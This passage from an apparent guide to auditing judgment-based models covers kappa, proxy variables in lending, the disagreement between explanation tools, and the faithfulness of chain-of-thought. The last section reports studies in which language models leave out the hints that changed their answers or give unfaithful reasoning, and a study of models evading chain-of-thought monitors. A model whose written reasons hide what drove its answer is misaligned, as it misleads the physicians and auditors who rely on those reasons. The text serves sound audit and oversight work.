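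The auditor can also compare kappa from year to year. This requires a fixed set of items, since kappa can change just because a feature has become rarer. The set also has to be large. With 100 items and chance agreement of 50%, a kappa of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.16, so a fall to 0.50 the next year could easily be due to chance. With 400 items, the margin shrinks to about 0.08. A rise in kappa may only mean that the dissenters have left the panel.

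The auditor then lists every rule that developers built into the model, such as deleted columns, penalty masks and rubric criteria, and looks for the record of the decision behind each one. A rule with no record may be one engineer's preference. For example, the instructions for checking a collapsed-lung detector listed "portable/supine" as a spurious cue, and a rule like that needs a record. If a recorded decision has no matching rule, nobody carried it out.

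Some judgments can also be checked against results, as the bank guidance recommends when a model relies heavily on expert judgment. If the committee expected the lender's new model to lead to 15 extra defaults and it leads to 40, the committee has to reopen the decision under the terms it recorded. But the number of defaults doesn't show whether it was fair to use the college's name.

### Auditing the model

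Even if the records are perfect, the model may not follow them. The most direct test is to change only the disputed feature and see whether the output changes. An auditor can rerun loan applications with a different college, erase the word "portable" from X-rays, or delete warfarin from a patient's question. If 30 of 1,000 loan decisions change, the model relies on the college in at least those cases. If none change, the share of similar applications where the college affects the decision is probably below 0.3%.

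The test has two weaknesses. Some edits create cases that could not exist, such as a law degree from a college without a law school, and a model's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The test also misses indirect use. If the developer has deleted the college from the inputs, changing it cannot affect the result, even if the model uses other variables as proxies for it.

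To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, the auditor should measure its performance on cases where the shortcut is absent, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. These cases are often scarce, which makes the audit imprecise. If a hospital has 200 films of collapsed lungs and 20% have no drain, the auditor has only 40 films for the most important test. If the model detected 75% of those, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the auditor should collect more drain-free films before approving the model.

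### A proxy that survives the removal of a variable

Suppose the lender has deleted the college's name, but its model still uses the town where each applicant opened their first bank account. Students often open an account near their college. In an invented group of 1,000 graduates, half went to college A and half to college B. 12% of A's graduates default, compared with 4% of B's, wherever they opened the account.

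| First account | Graduates of A | Graduates of B | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In college A's town | 400 | 100 | 52 | 10.4% |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 400 | 28 | 5.6% |

A well-fitted model that has the college's name gives the town no weight, because the town adds nothing to the forecast. Without the name, the town becomes the best substitute. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 8%, the original model refuses all 500 graduates of A. The new model refuses everyone who opened an account in A's town, including 400 of A's graduates and 100 of B's, so deleting the name spares only one in five of the graduates it was meant to help.

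To find such a proxy, an auditor trains a second model to predict the deleted variable from the remaining inputs. Here, the town alone predicts the college correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is available, but not that the lender's model uses it. The auditor therefore also has to look at the lender's model's decisions. It refuses 80% of A's graduates and 20% of B's. In real data, some of that gap might come from income or debts, which the lender may legitimately consider, so the auditor should compare applicants with similar incomes and debts.

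The lender could delete the town as well, but another variable might take its place. It could instead keep the college's name during training, so that the town gains no weight, and then score every applicant as if they had gone to the same college. In the example, everyone would have the same estimated risk, either 12% or 4% depending on which college the lender picked. Averaging the two estimates would give 8%, the default rate of the whole group. Doing this with race would put race into a credit model during training, which a lawyer would have to consider first.

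Testing for proxies of race also requires data on race, which a lender may not have. The amended AI Act allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the permission now extends beyond developers of high-risk systems because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. Whoever processes the data must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the test, so the decision record should include its method and results.

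### Why explanation tools cannot settle the question

An auditor can run a program that lists the features behind each decision and check the list for forbidden ones, but different programs can give different lists for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such programs at work, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting results. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal according to one program and against it according to another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary habit, such as trusting a favourite program, or did not know how to resolve them.

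Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement in several ways. The simplest is to count the features that appear in both tools' lists of the k most important features, then divide by k. If two tools each list five features for a loan refusal and have three in common, their agreement is 0.6. Other measures also compare the order of the features and whether each one raised or lowered the score.

Two tools can disagree without either being faulty, because they can measure different things. Suppose a credit score loses 20 points for each missed payment, up to 100 points, and 1 point for each $1,000 of debt. An applicant has missed ten payments and owes $30,000, while the average applicant has missed none and owes $10,000. Some tools measure the effect of a small change. One missed payment more or fewer wouldn't change this applicant's score, so these tools rank debt first. Other tools compare the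 applicant with the average one and attribute 100 lost points to missed payments and 20 to debt. Choosing a baseline for a refusal notice causes a similar problem.

If the auditor does not choose the explanation tool in advance, the developer can pick one whose list of features omits the forbidden one. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that developers can manipulate two of the most popular tools, LIME and SHAP, to make a biased model look fair.

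In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to train models on which the tools would agree, by adding a term to the loss function that penalizes disagreement between two tools. On housing data, those tools' agreement about which of two features mattered more rose from 87% to 96%. For a pair of tools not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. The models lost some accuracy but remained more accurate than simple linear ones.

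Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that agreement between explanation tools does not in itself make a model easier to interpret. Agreement would not have exposed the lender's proxy either. Every tool could correctly name the town as the main reason for a refusal, and an auditor searching the lists of reasons for "college" would find nothing. Explanation tools are more useful for suggesting what to test next, so an auditor who sees a town at the top of the list should ask what it stands for.

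### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can write out its reasons, but these may also leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. This is the same test as changing only the disputed feature, except that the tester also reads what the model wrote about it.

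Models can also give misleading reasons without a planted hint. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The two studies gave very different results for the same model. A single "faithfulness" score can therefore be misleading, because the result depends on what might have influenced the answer.

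Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on tasks too hard to complete without written steps. This is less reassuring for the reasons experts most often want to forbid, because a model that may need several written steps to work out a drug dose can still be swayed by a patient's race or insurance without writing anything about it.

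Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so a hospital should repeat the test on the model it uses. It could take 200 medical questions, change only the patient's insurance in each and count how often the advice changes. If the advice changes in 40 cases and the written reasoning mentions insurance in 10 of them, physicians who grade only that reasoning will miss the other 30.
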